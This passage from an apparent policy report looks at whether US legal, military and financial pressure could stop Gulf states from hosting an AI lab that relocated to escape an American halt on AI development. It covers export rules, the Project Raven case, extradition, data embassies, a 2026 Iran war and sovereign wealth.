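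US citizens and permanent residents remain "US persons" under export law wherever they live. The foreign branch of an American company is also a US person, but a separately incorporated Emirati subsidiary is not. A US person needs a licence to support certain activities abroad even when no American product is involved. In October 2022 BIS extended this requirement to work on advanced chip factories in China. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees within days to stop serving Chinese customers, and Americans left jobs at Chinese chip companies.

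BIS has no equivalent rule against training an AI model in the Gulf, and it might struggle to write one. Congress has authorised it to restrict Americans' work on weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military, security or intelligence services. A commercial laboratory at a university in Abu Dhabi does not obviously fall under any of these, but a team employed by the Emirati defence ministry would. Having a government agency absorb the project would make chips easiest to get, but could therefore also create the most legal risk for its American members. The president could also use emergency powers to sanction the project, which would make it illegal for Americans to work there under any employer.

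### Project Raven

The US government has already prosecuted Americans for skilled work in Abu Dhabi. Project Raven was a hacking operation that the UAE built with help from former US intelligence staff. They first worked for CyberPoint, an American contractor with US government approval to provide certain services to the Emirates. From late 2015 the UAE moved the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. DarkMatter offered CyberPoint's staff higher pay to join it, but some refused and went home.

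Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke joined DarkMatter as senior managers without a State Department licence, although their former employer had warned them that the work was a "defense service", for which an American needs one. According to US prosecutors, between 2016 and 2019 they oversaw the creation of tools that could break into a smartphone without any action by its owner, and DarkMatter's staff used such tools to get into accounts and devices around the world, including in the United States.

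In September 2021 the three men settled charges of conspiring to break arms export and computer crime laws. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if they kept to these terms:

- Baier was to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1,685,000.
- They had to cooperate fully with the Justice Department and the FBI.
- They gave up any security clearances and accepted a lifetime ban on holding a US one.
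- They could not take jobs that involved hacking into networks or exporting defence services, or work for certain Emirati organisations.

None of them went to prison, and the UAE kept what it had learned. A researcher tempted by a Gulf salary might conclude that the worst outcome was a large fine several years later. But Gericke was charged over his earlier work even though he had given up US citizenship by the time of the settlement. Congress reacted in 2022 by barring many intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave.

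The case is an imperfect guide to how the US would enforce a halt. Hacking for a foreign intelligence service violated a clear, decades-old licence requirement, whereas prosecutors would have to rely on newer rules to charge AI researchers. But a government that had stopped its whole AI industry out of fear would probably seek penalties harsher than fines.

### Extradition

The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In February 2022 it signed a mutual legal assistance treaty with the UAE, under which each country would help the other obtain evidence, freeze assets and find witnesses. Such a treaty needs the US Senate's approval to take effect and would not oblige the UAE to hand anyone over. Saudi Arabia and Qatar appear to have no comparable treaty with the United States.

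A Gulf ruler can still expel an unwanted foreigner without an extradition treaty. In 2020 Dubai police arrested Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian fraudster, and the UAE handed him to the FBI within weeks. A US court later sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison. Gulf governments protect their own citizens far more than foreigners. When a Saudi student awaiting trial for manslaughter in Oregon fled home in 2017, Saudi Arabia did not send him back.

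The Emirati constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and since 2021 the UAE has allowed rulers to nominate foreign scientists and other specialists for citizenship. Saudi Arabia has also naturalised researchers by royal order. A team offered only residence visas should probably worry, because the ruler would keep the option of handing its members over.

The researchers would be less safe when they travelled. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, as she changed planes in Vancouver, after the United States requested her extradition. She spent almost three years on bail. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a researcher could pass more safely through a state that had not joined the halt. The US government can also revoke a citizen's passport. The Supreme Court upheld that power in the 1981 case of Philip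 Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents from abroad.

### Whose law applies inside a Gulf data centre

Saudi police can enter a data centre in Riyadh regardless of the tenant's contract. American law can also apply there through the operator, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 a US court can order an American cloud company to produce data under its control even when the machines are abroad.

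Saudi Arabia has considered deliberately allowing foreign law to apply within its borders. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes "data embassies", data centres that would hold a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* likens them to ordinary embassies and describes both as part of the home country's territory. That overstates the protection, since under international law an embassy remains on the host's territory and the host only agrees not to enter. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* notes that the draft has not become law.

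The draft provides for three kinds of hub. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a data centre contractor's blog post, compares them as follows:

| Hub | Law governing the data | Operator | Role of Saudi courts | Agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Guest country's | Guest country | None | Required |
| Extended | Guest country's | Approved third party | Some assistance | Required |
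| Virtual | Client's home law | Saudi-registered company | Limited | Not required |

A data embassy would largely leave an American project exposed to a US halt. In a private or extended hub set up with the United States, the halt would apply inside the building by agreement. In a virtual hub, an American company would remain subject to US law. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, relays a Bloomberg suggestion that the hub law could give the US government control over computing power in Saudi Arabia, to keep military AI from reaching China through companies such as Humain.

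The project could try to use the draft Saudi law by registering a new company in a country outside the halt and becoming that country's client. But the US government would still treat the weights as American, and the other country would have to tolerate the arrangement. Ordinary Saudi law would serve the project better than the draft, because it would give no foreign court a recognised role. The "digital embassies" that G42 offers have the same drawback as the draft. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone applies English common law to business disputes, which might reassure investors, but Emirati criminal law still covers the zone.

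### Beyond recall

An obvious objection is that the law acts too late. No court can retrieve every copy of a file, and none of the three governments has to surrender the people who know how to use it. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only when officials can track and inspect something physical, such as a serial number or a storage site, and the weights have neither. It adds that the June order showed other countries how risky it is to depend on American models. That could give a Gulf ruler a reason to want his own copy.

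The reply is right about the file, but American law would still reach almost everyone the team dealt with. BIS could put the project on its Entity List, which bars suppliers worldwide from sending listed organisations most American technology without a licence. G42 or Humain would risk being listed too if they handled weights they knew had been exported illegally. An American engineer could no longer fix the team's machines or sell it software. The researchers might lose their shares in their old company, their freedom to travel and the chance to return home.

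Those losses would also shrink the team before it left. After the 2022 chip rule, many Americans stopped work almost at once, while at DarkMatter some stayed for years despite clear warnings. A project would probably see both reactions. People with children in American schools or large shareholdings would be more likely to stay behind, and those who left might not be the ones who knew how to keep a large training run going. A couple of dozen people might be enough to run the existing model, but training its successor would take many more, as well as hardware from outside suppliers.

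Under a halt, however, the stolen or exported copy would keep its value for longer, because American companies would not be releasing better models every few months. This makes the offer more attractive to a ruler and harder to undo. He could expel the team and hand over the disks, but US officials could not be sure that he had not kept a copy. They might therefore keep punishing him after he had given in, and he would have to consider that before letting the weights into the country.

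## Whether US military protection would deter a host

Losing American military protection could be worse for a Gulf state than losing chips, because it could endanger the state itself and not just its AI industry. Since February 2026 Iran has repeatedly fired missiles and drones at the Gulf monarchies. If the United States threatened to withdraw its protection, a ruler would consider what it had promised him, how well that protection had worked, and whether a president would really carry out the threat over an AI project.

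### What the United States has promised

None of the three monarchies has a mutual defence treaty like those the US Senate approved for NATO, Japan and South Korea. Qatar has the closest equivalent, an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, 2025). Under the order, the United States will treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security, and will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for any Arab country.

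Trump's executive order pledging to defend Qatar came three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. AP's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) reported that it was unclear how much weight the pledge carried. Under the order's last section, Qatar has no right that it could enforce in court, and a president can cancel an executive order by signing another. The order also mentions critical infrastructure, which might include a large data centre, so the United States could be promising to defend the building in which a fleeing project was evading a US halt. A president would probably revoke the order rather than accept that reading.

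Saudi Arabia has two newer but weaker commitments. In November 2025 Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes easier access for American defence firms, Saudi payments towards US costs, and a Saudi statement that the United States is its primary strategic partner, but no promise to defend the kingdom. Trump also announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, as Qatar already was. He formally granted that status on 13 January 2026 in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026).

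Major non-NATO ally status brings no security commitment, as Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington* points out. DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia's designation as a major non-NATO ally* (2025) lists the practical benefits. An ally can borrow equipment for joint research and store American war reserves on its territory, and its companies can bid to repair US military equipment abroad. Its list of allies at that date included Bahrain and Kuwait but not the UAE.

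In September 2024, President Biden named the UAE a "Major Defense Partner", a title only India then held. Congress had written India's status into a defence law in 2016, while the UAE's seems to rest on a joint statement by the two presidents and a letter of intent from May 2025, which set out plans for joint training and weapons development. The UAE therefore has the least formal promise of the three, although it has the most AI hardware to protect.

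| State | Commitment | Legal form | How a president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | To respond to an armed attack, by force if necessary | Executive order | Sign a new order, with immediate effect |
| Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Privileges of a major non-NATO ally | Designation under a US statute | Give Congress 30 days' notice |
| Saudi Arabia | Closer defence cooperation and shared costs | Agreement between governments | Probably by notice to Saudi Arabia |
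| UAE | Closer defence cooperation | Joint statement and letter of intent | Announce it |

The U.S. Code's *Designation of major non-NATO allies* requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before granting or terminating that status, but does not give Congress a vote. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate. Gulf rulers have no such safeguard, and their countries could lose all their formal protection within about a month.

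### Bases and weapons

A Gulf ruler relies more on the American forces in his country than on any written agreement, because an attack on them would probably draw in the United States. Before the war, Qatar's Al Udeid Air Base housed about 10,000 American troops and the forward headquarters of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The UAE had about 3,500 American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base near Abu Dhabi, and US Navy ships often called at Dubai's port of Jebel Ali. Saudi Arabia had 2,000 to 3,000, many of them at Prince Sultan Air Base, south-east of Riyadh.

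All three states also defend themselves with American equipment. They own Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia also have THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. These systems use up interceptor missiles quickly. In January 2026, the US approved Saudi Arabia's purchase of 730 Patriot interceptors and related equipment for $9 billion, according to *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), a notice from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales. The manufacturer delivered around 600 interceptors of this type to all its customers in 2025, so even a willing US government would need years to fill the order.

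Four days later the same agency announced approval of $3 billion of support for Saudi Arabia's F-15 fighters, including spare parts, repairs and classified software. Saudi Arabia owns the aircraft but would struggle to keep them flying for long without these deliveries. The standard contract for such government-to-government sales lets the United States suspend or cancel them when its national interest requires. A president who wanted to punish a host could begin by delaying a shipment, which would attract much less attention than withdrawing troops.

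### The war so far

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and the Gulf monarchies, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf exports most of its oil and gas. Its strikes on Saudi Arabia damaged the Ras Tanura refinery and the US embassy in Riyadh. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran.

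A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, though both sides broke it at times. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm* (Pinfold and Ghuloom, 2026) argues that the memorandum's 14 points left out some of the monarchies' main security concerns. The truce collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. In the autumn the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, went on the offensive there and fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

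The war was still going on in early December. Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Middle East conflict* that Trump had said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, and that the Houthis had reported Saudi air strikes on Yemeni cities. Qatar's prime minister said that mediation attempts sometimes reached a "stalemate situation", according to AP's *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026).

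### What happened to the data centres

Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among Iran's first targets. Drones hit them in early March, damaging the buildings and cutting the power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack, citing Amazon's support for the US military, and later released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after the truce collapsed.

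After six months of recovery efforts, Amazon announced in September that it could not restore the data held only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres). Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

Most customers had resumed work by then, because they restored backups in Amazon's other regions. A fleeing project could also keep copies of its model weights elsewhere and avoid losing months of training. But it would have few places to run them, because the United States would presumably bar it from American clouds and the host could not quickly replace ruined chips. Alexander estimates that a 100-megawatt site costs $1 billion to $2 billion, while the drones that threaten it cost tens of thousands of dollars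 each.

Wartime delays and costs also push returns on building in the UAE below American ones, according to a cost model by two Just Security contributors. The model assumes that war insurance costs only 0.5 percent of the capital cost a year, or $5 million on a $1 billion site. That premium would cover the total loss of the site once in 200 years. Amazon lost a third of its UAE zones in the first days of the war. One bad year does not establish how often such losses will happen, but the premium looks too low, which would mean the model overstates returns in the UAE.

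Unlike an ordinary tenant, a fleeing project cannot respond to lower returns in the Gulf by building in Texas, so the risk of losing its site matters more to it than how those returns compare with American ones. The host's other customers would still care about returns, and they might object to sharing a campus with a project that gave both Iran and the United States a reason to want the campus closed.

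Companies have not abandoned the region. Alexander finished an optimistic paper on Gulf AI just before the war and revised it after the first strikes, but still expected the region to remain prominent. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans there "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in sounding confident. Satellite images cited by Just Security, which show work continuing at Stargate UAE, are better evidence.

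### Two readings of the war

A ruler could take the war as proof that he cannot do without American air defence. His cities, desalination plants and oil terminals are minutes by missile from Iranian launch sites, and the best weapons for protecting them are American. Every salvo uses up interceptors that only the United States can replace in quantity. The UAE moved closer to the United States while under fire. To such a ruler, hosting the project would seem reckless, because Iran could exploit a gap in the defences within days, long before the project produced anything.

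A Gulf ruler could also conclude that his ties to the US had led Iran to attack. Iran has said that any country that lets others use its territory for attacks on Iran is a legitimate target, and the Revolutionary Guard targeted Amazon because it was American. In June 2025, Iran had already fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the US air base in Qatar, in reply to US strikes on its nuclear sites. Having the base there did not stop Israel from bombing Doha that September. When the June 2026 deal was announced, Nakhoul (2026), in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*, reported that confidence in US protection was "deeply shaken", citing Gulf officials, diplomats and analysts.

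Just Security applies the second reading to AI, arguing that the monarchies did not secure American protection with their AI deals and instead had to cope with the consequences of a war that the United States started. This weakens one argument for building American AI in the Gulf, but it does not show that a monarchy would be safer if the Americans left during the war. Iran might spare a country that expelled US forces, or it might press harder against a weaker neighbour whose air force had already bombed Iran.

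Both readings can be true, because a ruler can resent a protector he still needs. Over ten years he could reduce that need by buying other weapons, putting data centres underground and improving relations with Iran. Over the next six months he has to shoot down incoming missiles and drones, so an American threat to withdraw protection would hurt him most in that period.

The earlier numerical example gives an idea of how far the ruler's confidence in US protection would have to fall. It assumed that everything the host gets from the United States is worth 100 points, that hosting carries a 60 percent chance of losing it, and that the expected gain from hosting is 30 points. Hosting breaks even with refusing when the possible loss is 50 points, because 60 percent of 50 is 30. If military protection made up half of the original 100 points, the ruler would have to consider it worthless before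 hosting became attractive. A ruler whose confidence had been shaken would probably still value the protection well above zero.

### What the United States needs from the Gulf

The United States also needs the Gulf's bases and cooperation, and the war has increased that need. American forces fighting Iran rely on runways, ports, radar sites and fuel on the Arab side of the Gulf. The executive order on Qatar lists the country's hosting of US forces and its work as a mediator among the reasons for the guarantee. A president who pulled American forces out of Qatar to punish it would lose the US military's regional headquarters during the war.

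The UAE has already used its wartime help to obtain looser US rules on AI chips. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials went to the White House after the fighting started. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits as a major defence partner. In July, the US government eased the chip rules, citing the UAE's wartime help. At the same time, it lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes and on some military goods, saying this would equip Emirati forces to support American interests.

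A Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Just Security found that the UAE had made no new security commitments in return. The episode suggests that an Emirati ruler who received an offer from a fleeing project could cite his help against Iran when telling the Americans what he wanted in return for refusing. But it is weak evidence that the Americans would tolerate hosting, because in July the UAE was asking to buy more American chips under American rules, which the administration already favoured.

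Neighbours also limit what any one state can demand. In 2003 the United States moved its regional air operations centre from Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia to Al Udeid in Qatar, after Saudi Arabia restricted its use for attacks on other countries. The United States could move again if another monarchy would take its forces. Moving would be much harder under fire, and Iran would have a reason to attack whichever country accepted them. Even so, Qatar would have to worry that Saudi Arabia or the UAE might offer a replacement base, since both were its rivals during the blockade of 2017 to 2021.

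The president and the Pentagon did not act together when Saudi Arabia, the UAE and two other countries cut ties with Qatar in June 2017. Trump at first publicly sided with the four countries, but American forces kept operating from Al Udeid air base in Qatar throughout the dispute. A Gulf ruler might infer that generals who need a base would resist closing it over an AI company. He could not count on this if the president and the generals both saw the project as a military danger.

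### Other protectors

Saudi Arabia has the best-known alternative to US protection. In September 2025, eight days after Israel bombed Doha, it signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan that treats aggression against either country as aggression against both. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and one of the largest armies in the Muslim world. Neither government has made clear whether the agreement covers the nuclear arsenal.

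The war has given some indication of how much protection the pact offers. Pakistan has taken part in the defence of Saudi Arabia, but it also brokered the ceasefire of April 2026 between the United States and Iran. It shares a long border with Iran and has good reason to avoid a full war there. Pakistani troops and pilots could help the kingdom, but Pakistan has no large stock of advanced interceptors to send. It also needs American goodwill for its F-16 fighters and for loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has the largest share of votes. Pakistan would be unlikely to side with Saudi Arabia in a quarrel with the United States over an AI project.

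Greece and Ukraine have also helped to defend Saudi Arabia. Greece has kept a Patriot battery there since 2021, but the battery depends on American missiles and on US permission to use them abroad. Ukraine has unusual experience of shooting down Iranian-designed drones cheaply, which would help protect a data centre but would not stop ballistic missiles.

The UAE has a French base in Abu Dhabi and has ordered 80 French Rafale fighters. It and Saudi Arabia have both bought South Korean interceptors, the closest available substitute for the Patriot in some roles. Qatar has a Turkish base. These ties would partly offset the loss of American support, but France, Turkey and South Korea are American allies and could join the halt. South Korea depends on US troops for its own defence, so it would find it hard to refuse an American request to withhold interceptors.

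The monarchies can also help each other. Borbon and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence cooperation agreement on 30 November 2026. Less than six years earlier, Saudi Arabia was still blockading Qatar. However, both armed forces use American missiles and aircraft, so if the United States refused to resupply one of them and the other shared its stocks, the shortage would soon affect both.

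China is the only country outside the American alliances that might want the project's model enough to offer protection in exchange for it. It sells drones and missiles to the Gulf states, and it buys most of Iran's oil exports, which gives it some influence over the country attacking them. During the war it has mostly worked through diplomacy. In March, it and Pakistan proposed a five-point peace plan, and Trump asked it to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

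China has never promised to defend a Gulf state. Its only acknowledged military base in the wider region is in Djibouti, in East Africa, and China would need years to build an air defence network to replace the American one. It might be able to protect the host sooner by persuading Iran not to attack. But the ruler would then be relying on Iran, which attacked his country in 2026, to hold back, and on China to keep pressing Iran even after China had a copy of the model weights.

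### Could a president credibly threaten to withdraw?

No American official appears to have linked the defence of the Gulf to a halt on AI. The closest precedent is from April 2020, during a Saudi oil price war with Russia. Trump told Crown Prince Mohammed that unless producers cut their output, he could not stop Congress from passing a law to withdraw US troops, according to Reuters. Ten days later Saudi Arabia and other producers agreed to the largest cut in history. The pandemic had already sharply reduced demand for oil, and low prices were hurting Saudi Arabia too, so the threat may only have hastened a decision the Saudis were close to making. Still, Trump had used American protection to seek something other than military cooperation, and it seemed to work.

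The Biden administration was less successful. In October 2022, weeks before the midterm elections, Saudi Arabia and its partners cut oil production against American wishes. President Biden promised "consequences", but US forces stayed and the relationship soon recovered. A ruler could treat either case as a precedent, but neither involved a technology that the US government considered too dangerous to develop at home. A president who believed AI was that dangerous would accept more damage to American interests than one concerned about petrol prices.

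In 2021 the United States also withdrew a THAAD system and Patriot batteries from Saudi Arabia while the Houthis were still firing at the kingdom. It did so to free them for use elsewhere, not as a punishment, but a ruler who remembers the withdrawal knows that the United States can remove air defences even from a partner under attack.

A complete withdrawal of US protection is hard to believe during the present war. It would leave American troops without cover unless they left too, disrupt the campaign against Iran, and give Iran a victory it had not won by fighting. It would also make other allies doubt their own protection. Withdrawal would remove the American officers and intelligence links through which the US government might learn what the project was doing.

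Threats of smaller steps are easier to believe. A president could delay interceptors, hold back software for fighters, or stop sharing some of the satellite warnings that Gulf crews use to track where a missile is heading. He could also start the 30-day process to end Qatar's or Saudi Arabia's ally status. Each step would do the United States little harm at first, and he could reverse it if the host expelled the team. Because interceptors are so scarce, he could send a shipment elsewhere without admitting that he was punishing the host. The host's ruler would still notice, and a quiet delay might sway him more than a public ultimatum because he could give way without losing face.

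These measures also carry risks for the United States. If a late shipment let an Iranian missile through, it might kill Americans at the same base. The host could retaliate by restricting flights. Slow pressure also gives a determined ruler time, which a fleeing project needs most.

A threat to withdraw protection works only if the ruler expects to keep that protection by obeying. The war may have damaged American influence more than any doubt about a president's resolve. In the numerical example, suppose the 60 percent is the ruler's estimate of the chance that he loses American support if he hosts the project, and that he sees a 30 percent chance of losing it even if he refuses. Hosting then adds only 30 percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of 30 points, which equals the expected gain. A ruler who thought the Americans were fairly likely to leave anyway would have much less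 reason to refuse the project.

American politics could strengthen that suspicion. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, partly because the war was unpopular and had affected prices. By then the Pentagon put the war's cost at $48.3 billion. A new Congress tired of the conflict might welcome a reason to bring forces home, which would make a president's threat to withdraw them more believable, as it did in 2020. But a ruler would then also expect the American presence to shrink whatever he decided about AI. To deter him, the president would have to both threaten to withdraw protection and offer firmer protection if he refused the project, such as a treaty or guaranteed deliveries of interceptors.

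The president could also limit the threat to the project by announcing that US crews would keep defending the host's cities and the American bases, but not the data centre where the team worked. Iran has already named Gulf data centres as targets, and commanders short of interceptors have to choose what to cover. The host could move its own Patriot batteries to the site, but it would have to take them from an airport, a refinery or a desalination plant, and ask the United States for more missiles when its own ran out.

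## Oil wealth, sovereign funds and access to Western finance

A ruler willing to accept weaker air defences would still need money to run the project. He would also have to consider the risk to his country's foreign investments, which the US government could reach more easily than a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### What a leading AI company costs

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives unusually detailed figures for its spending. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), the company's expenses were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure. That is a rate of $46 billion a year, and it was rising. Third-quarter figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply expenses of $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. That total includes $2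 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5 billion for computing capacity hired at short notice. Such capacity cost far more than capacity under long contracts, and a fleeing project would have to hire at short notice too.

Anthropic's revenue from customers over the nine months was $33.2 billion, or 96 percent of its expenses. A project in the Gulf would lose most of its Western customers, so the host would have to pay most of its expenses. If the host took over the whole company, it would also take on computing and infrastructure contracts worth about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027.

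But no Gulf state has enough chips for a project of that size. Renting the roughly 70,000 chips that Abu Dhabi's finished buildings could hold would cost about $2.5 billion a year, at $4 an hour for each chip. Paying 200 researchers an average of $5 million each would add $1 billion. On these assumptions, a project limited to the hardware already in place would cost $3.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends.

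### What each state could afford

The table compares each country's sovereign wealth with Anthropic's $46 billion a year. The 5 percent return is an assumption, and the Qatari total is an outside estimate.

| State | Fund assets | A year's return at 5 percent | $46 billion as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Over $2 trillion | $100 billion | 2 percent |
| Saudi Arabia (PIF) | About $900 billion | $45 billion | 5 percent |
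| Qatar (QIA) | Roughly $550 billion | $28 billion | 8 percent |

The Emirati figure comes from a statement by Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, published in The National (2026). He was rebutting a suggestion that the UAE needed financial help, so he had a reason to stress its strength. Independent estimates of its funds are similar, however. Most of the money belongs to Abu Dhabi, which could fund a project as large as Anthropic for years without selling assets. Abu Dhabi also borrowed abroad before the war, though its debt was small compared with its assets. A pipeline to the port of Fujairah lets the emirate export part of its oil without using the Strait of Hormuz.

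*Saudi Arabia* has to borrow. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that oil averaged $88.7 a barrel in the first nine months of 2026, which made up for a fall in output from 9.3 million to 7.9 million barrels a day. Revenue for the year should slightly exceed the budget. But the government overspent by 9 percent on food stockpiles, support for public service companies and military plans, and it now expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9 percent of GDP, instead of the 165 billion riyals it had budgeted. It plans a deficit of $51 billion in 2027, when its financing costs will rise by 31 percent. A project as expensive as Anthropic would nearly double the 2027 deficit.

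Saudi Arabia's finance minister says the country does not need to draw on its reserves (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves*, 2026). That is plausible as long as investors keep lending. In a Chinese report on the budget, *沙特2027年预算出炉*, 刘 (2026) puts public debt at $512 billion, or 35.9 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027, and the government's reserves at the central bank at about $106 billion. The Public Investment Fund (PIF) is much larger than those reserves, but over half of its assets appear to be in Saudi companies and building projects that it could not sell quickly.

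Qatar has lost far more income. In the third quarter of 2026 its government took in 17.1 billion riyals ($4.7 billion) and spent 39.9 billion, according to The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026). Salaries alone used up almost all the revenue. Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026), a Turkish report, says that oil and gas revenue fell 75 percent from a year earlier because the Hormuz crisis disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas. Qatar has no pipeline to carry that gas around the strait.

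Qatar's deficit would be $25 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and QIA's assets could cover that for about 22 years. Funding a small project as well would shorten this to about 19 years, and funding one as expensive as Anthropic would shorten it to fewer than eight. Qatar has a larger deficit for its size than Saudi Arabia, but it can cover the deficit by selling assets, while Saudi Arabia depends on lenders.

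The war has not stopped the Gulf's funds from investing. They completed a record 108 deals, worth $53.9 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026), although DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) had suggested in March that they might keep more money at home. The National (2026) reported in June that only the Qatar Investment Authority had slowed down. But a Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni of Reuters that governments would have to work out how to cover their losses once the war was over. Rulers who have to repair ports and gas plants might be less willing to fund an expensive, risky AI project.

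### The dollar pegs

The three states depend on dollars at home as well as abroad. Each central bank fixes the price of a dollar, at 3.75 Saudi riyals, 3.6725 Emirati dirhams or 3.64 Qatari riyals. These pegs keep the price of imported food steady and assure foreign investors and migrant workers that the money they earn will keep its value. To maintain the peg, a central bank must sell dollars to any bank that asks for them, and many banks will ask at once if people begin to doubt that the peg will hold.

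Al Otaiba put the UAE central bank's reserves at more than $300 billion and deposits in the country's banks at about $1.5 trillion. If customers tried to convert a fifth of those deposits into US dollars, they would exhaust the reserves. The central bank could raise interest rates or limit withdrawals, and the ruler could bring money home from the sovereign funds. Qatar did this in 2017, when it moved more than $20 billion from QIA into local banks after its neighbours cut ties. That worked because QIA could sell foreign assets and transfer the proceeds.

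Dollar payments generally pass through American banks. A Gulf bank holds a correspondent account with a large bank in New York. When an Emirati importer pays a South Korean supplier in dollars, the money moves between two such accounts under US law, although neither company is American. This is called dollar clearing, and a bank that loses access to it can no longer pay its customers' foreign suppliers in dollars or easily collect dollars for their oil. A central bank in that position might own large reserves and still be unable to deliver them to anyone exchanging dirhams.

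The rouble lost about a third of its value in the two weeks after the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves in 2022. It recovered within months because Russia still earned a great deal from oil and gas and stopped people from moving money out. The Gulf states would find it harder to recover this way because the war has cut their exports, and a ban on moving money out would drive away the foreign companies and wealthy residents that Dubai needs.

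The Emirati government has asked the United States for help with its dollar supply. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that many Gulf allies wanted swap lines, which let a foreign central bank exchange its own currency for dollars. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) argues that the requests had more to do with politics than with a shortage of money. According to Fortune (2026), the UAE's trade minister called a swap line "an elite matter" and not a bailout. Fortune reported in June that the UAE and the United States had not yet reached a deal.

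A swap line would suit a bargain over a fleeing AI project, because the ruler would gain dollars and status while the US government would be lending against collateral. A president could provide only a limited one himself, through the Treasury. According to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the* (2026), the Treasury's fund for such purposes holds around $218 billion, while the Federal Reserve has no fixed limit and lent nearly $600 billion through swap lines at the peak in 2008. However, the Federal Reserve makes its own decisions, at least formally.

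Emirati officials reportedly warned that they might have to use Chinese yuan if dollars ran short (Ma 2026, *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*). Yuan would be useful to a host that the United States had cut off, because China buys Gulf oil and sells most of the goods a Gulf economy needs. But the central bank could not defend a dollar peg with yuan unless it could exchange them for dollars. Otherwise, it would probably have to drop the peg or tie the dirham to something else, during a war and a quarrel with the country's main protector.

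### How the United States could use finance against a host

The mildest measure would be to slow Gulf investment in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and many smaller stakes in firms with sensitive technology. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that US officials had made Aramco's venture fund sell its shares in Rain, an American AI chip start-up. If a Gulf fund tried to buy control of a halted company, the committee could stop the purchase before anyone had to consider sanctions. It could also delay unrelated deals by the same fund, which would do the United States little harm and would be easy to reverse.

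The next step would be to sanction the project's company. The Treasury can put it on its blocked list under the president's emergency powers. Americans must then stop dealing with the company, and American banks must freeze its money. The same applies to any company in which blocked owners hold 50 percent or more.

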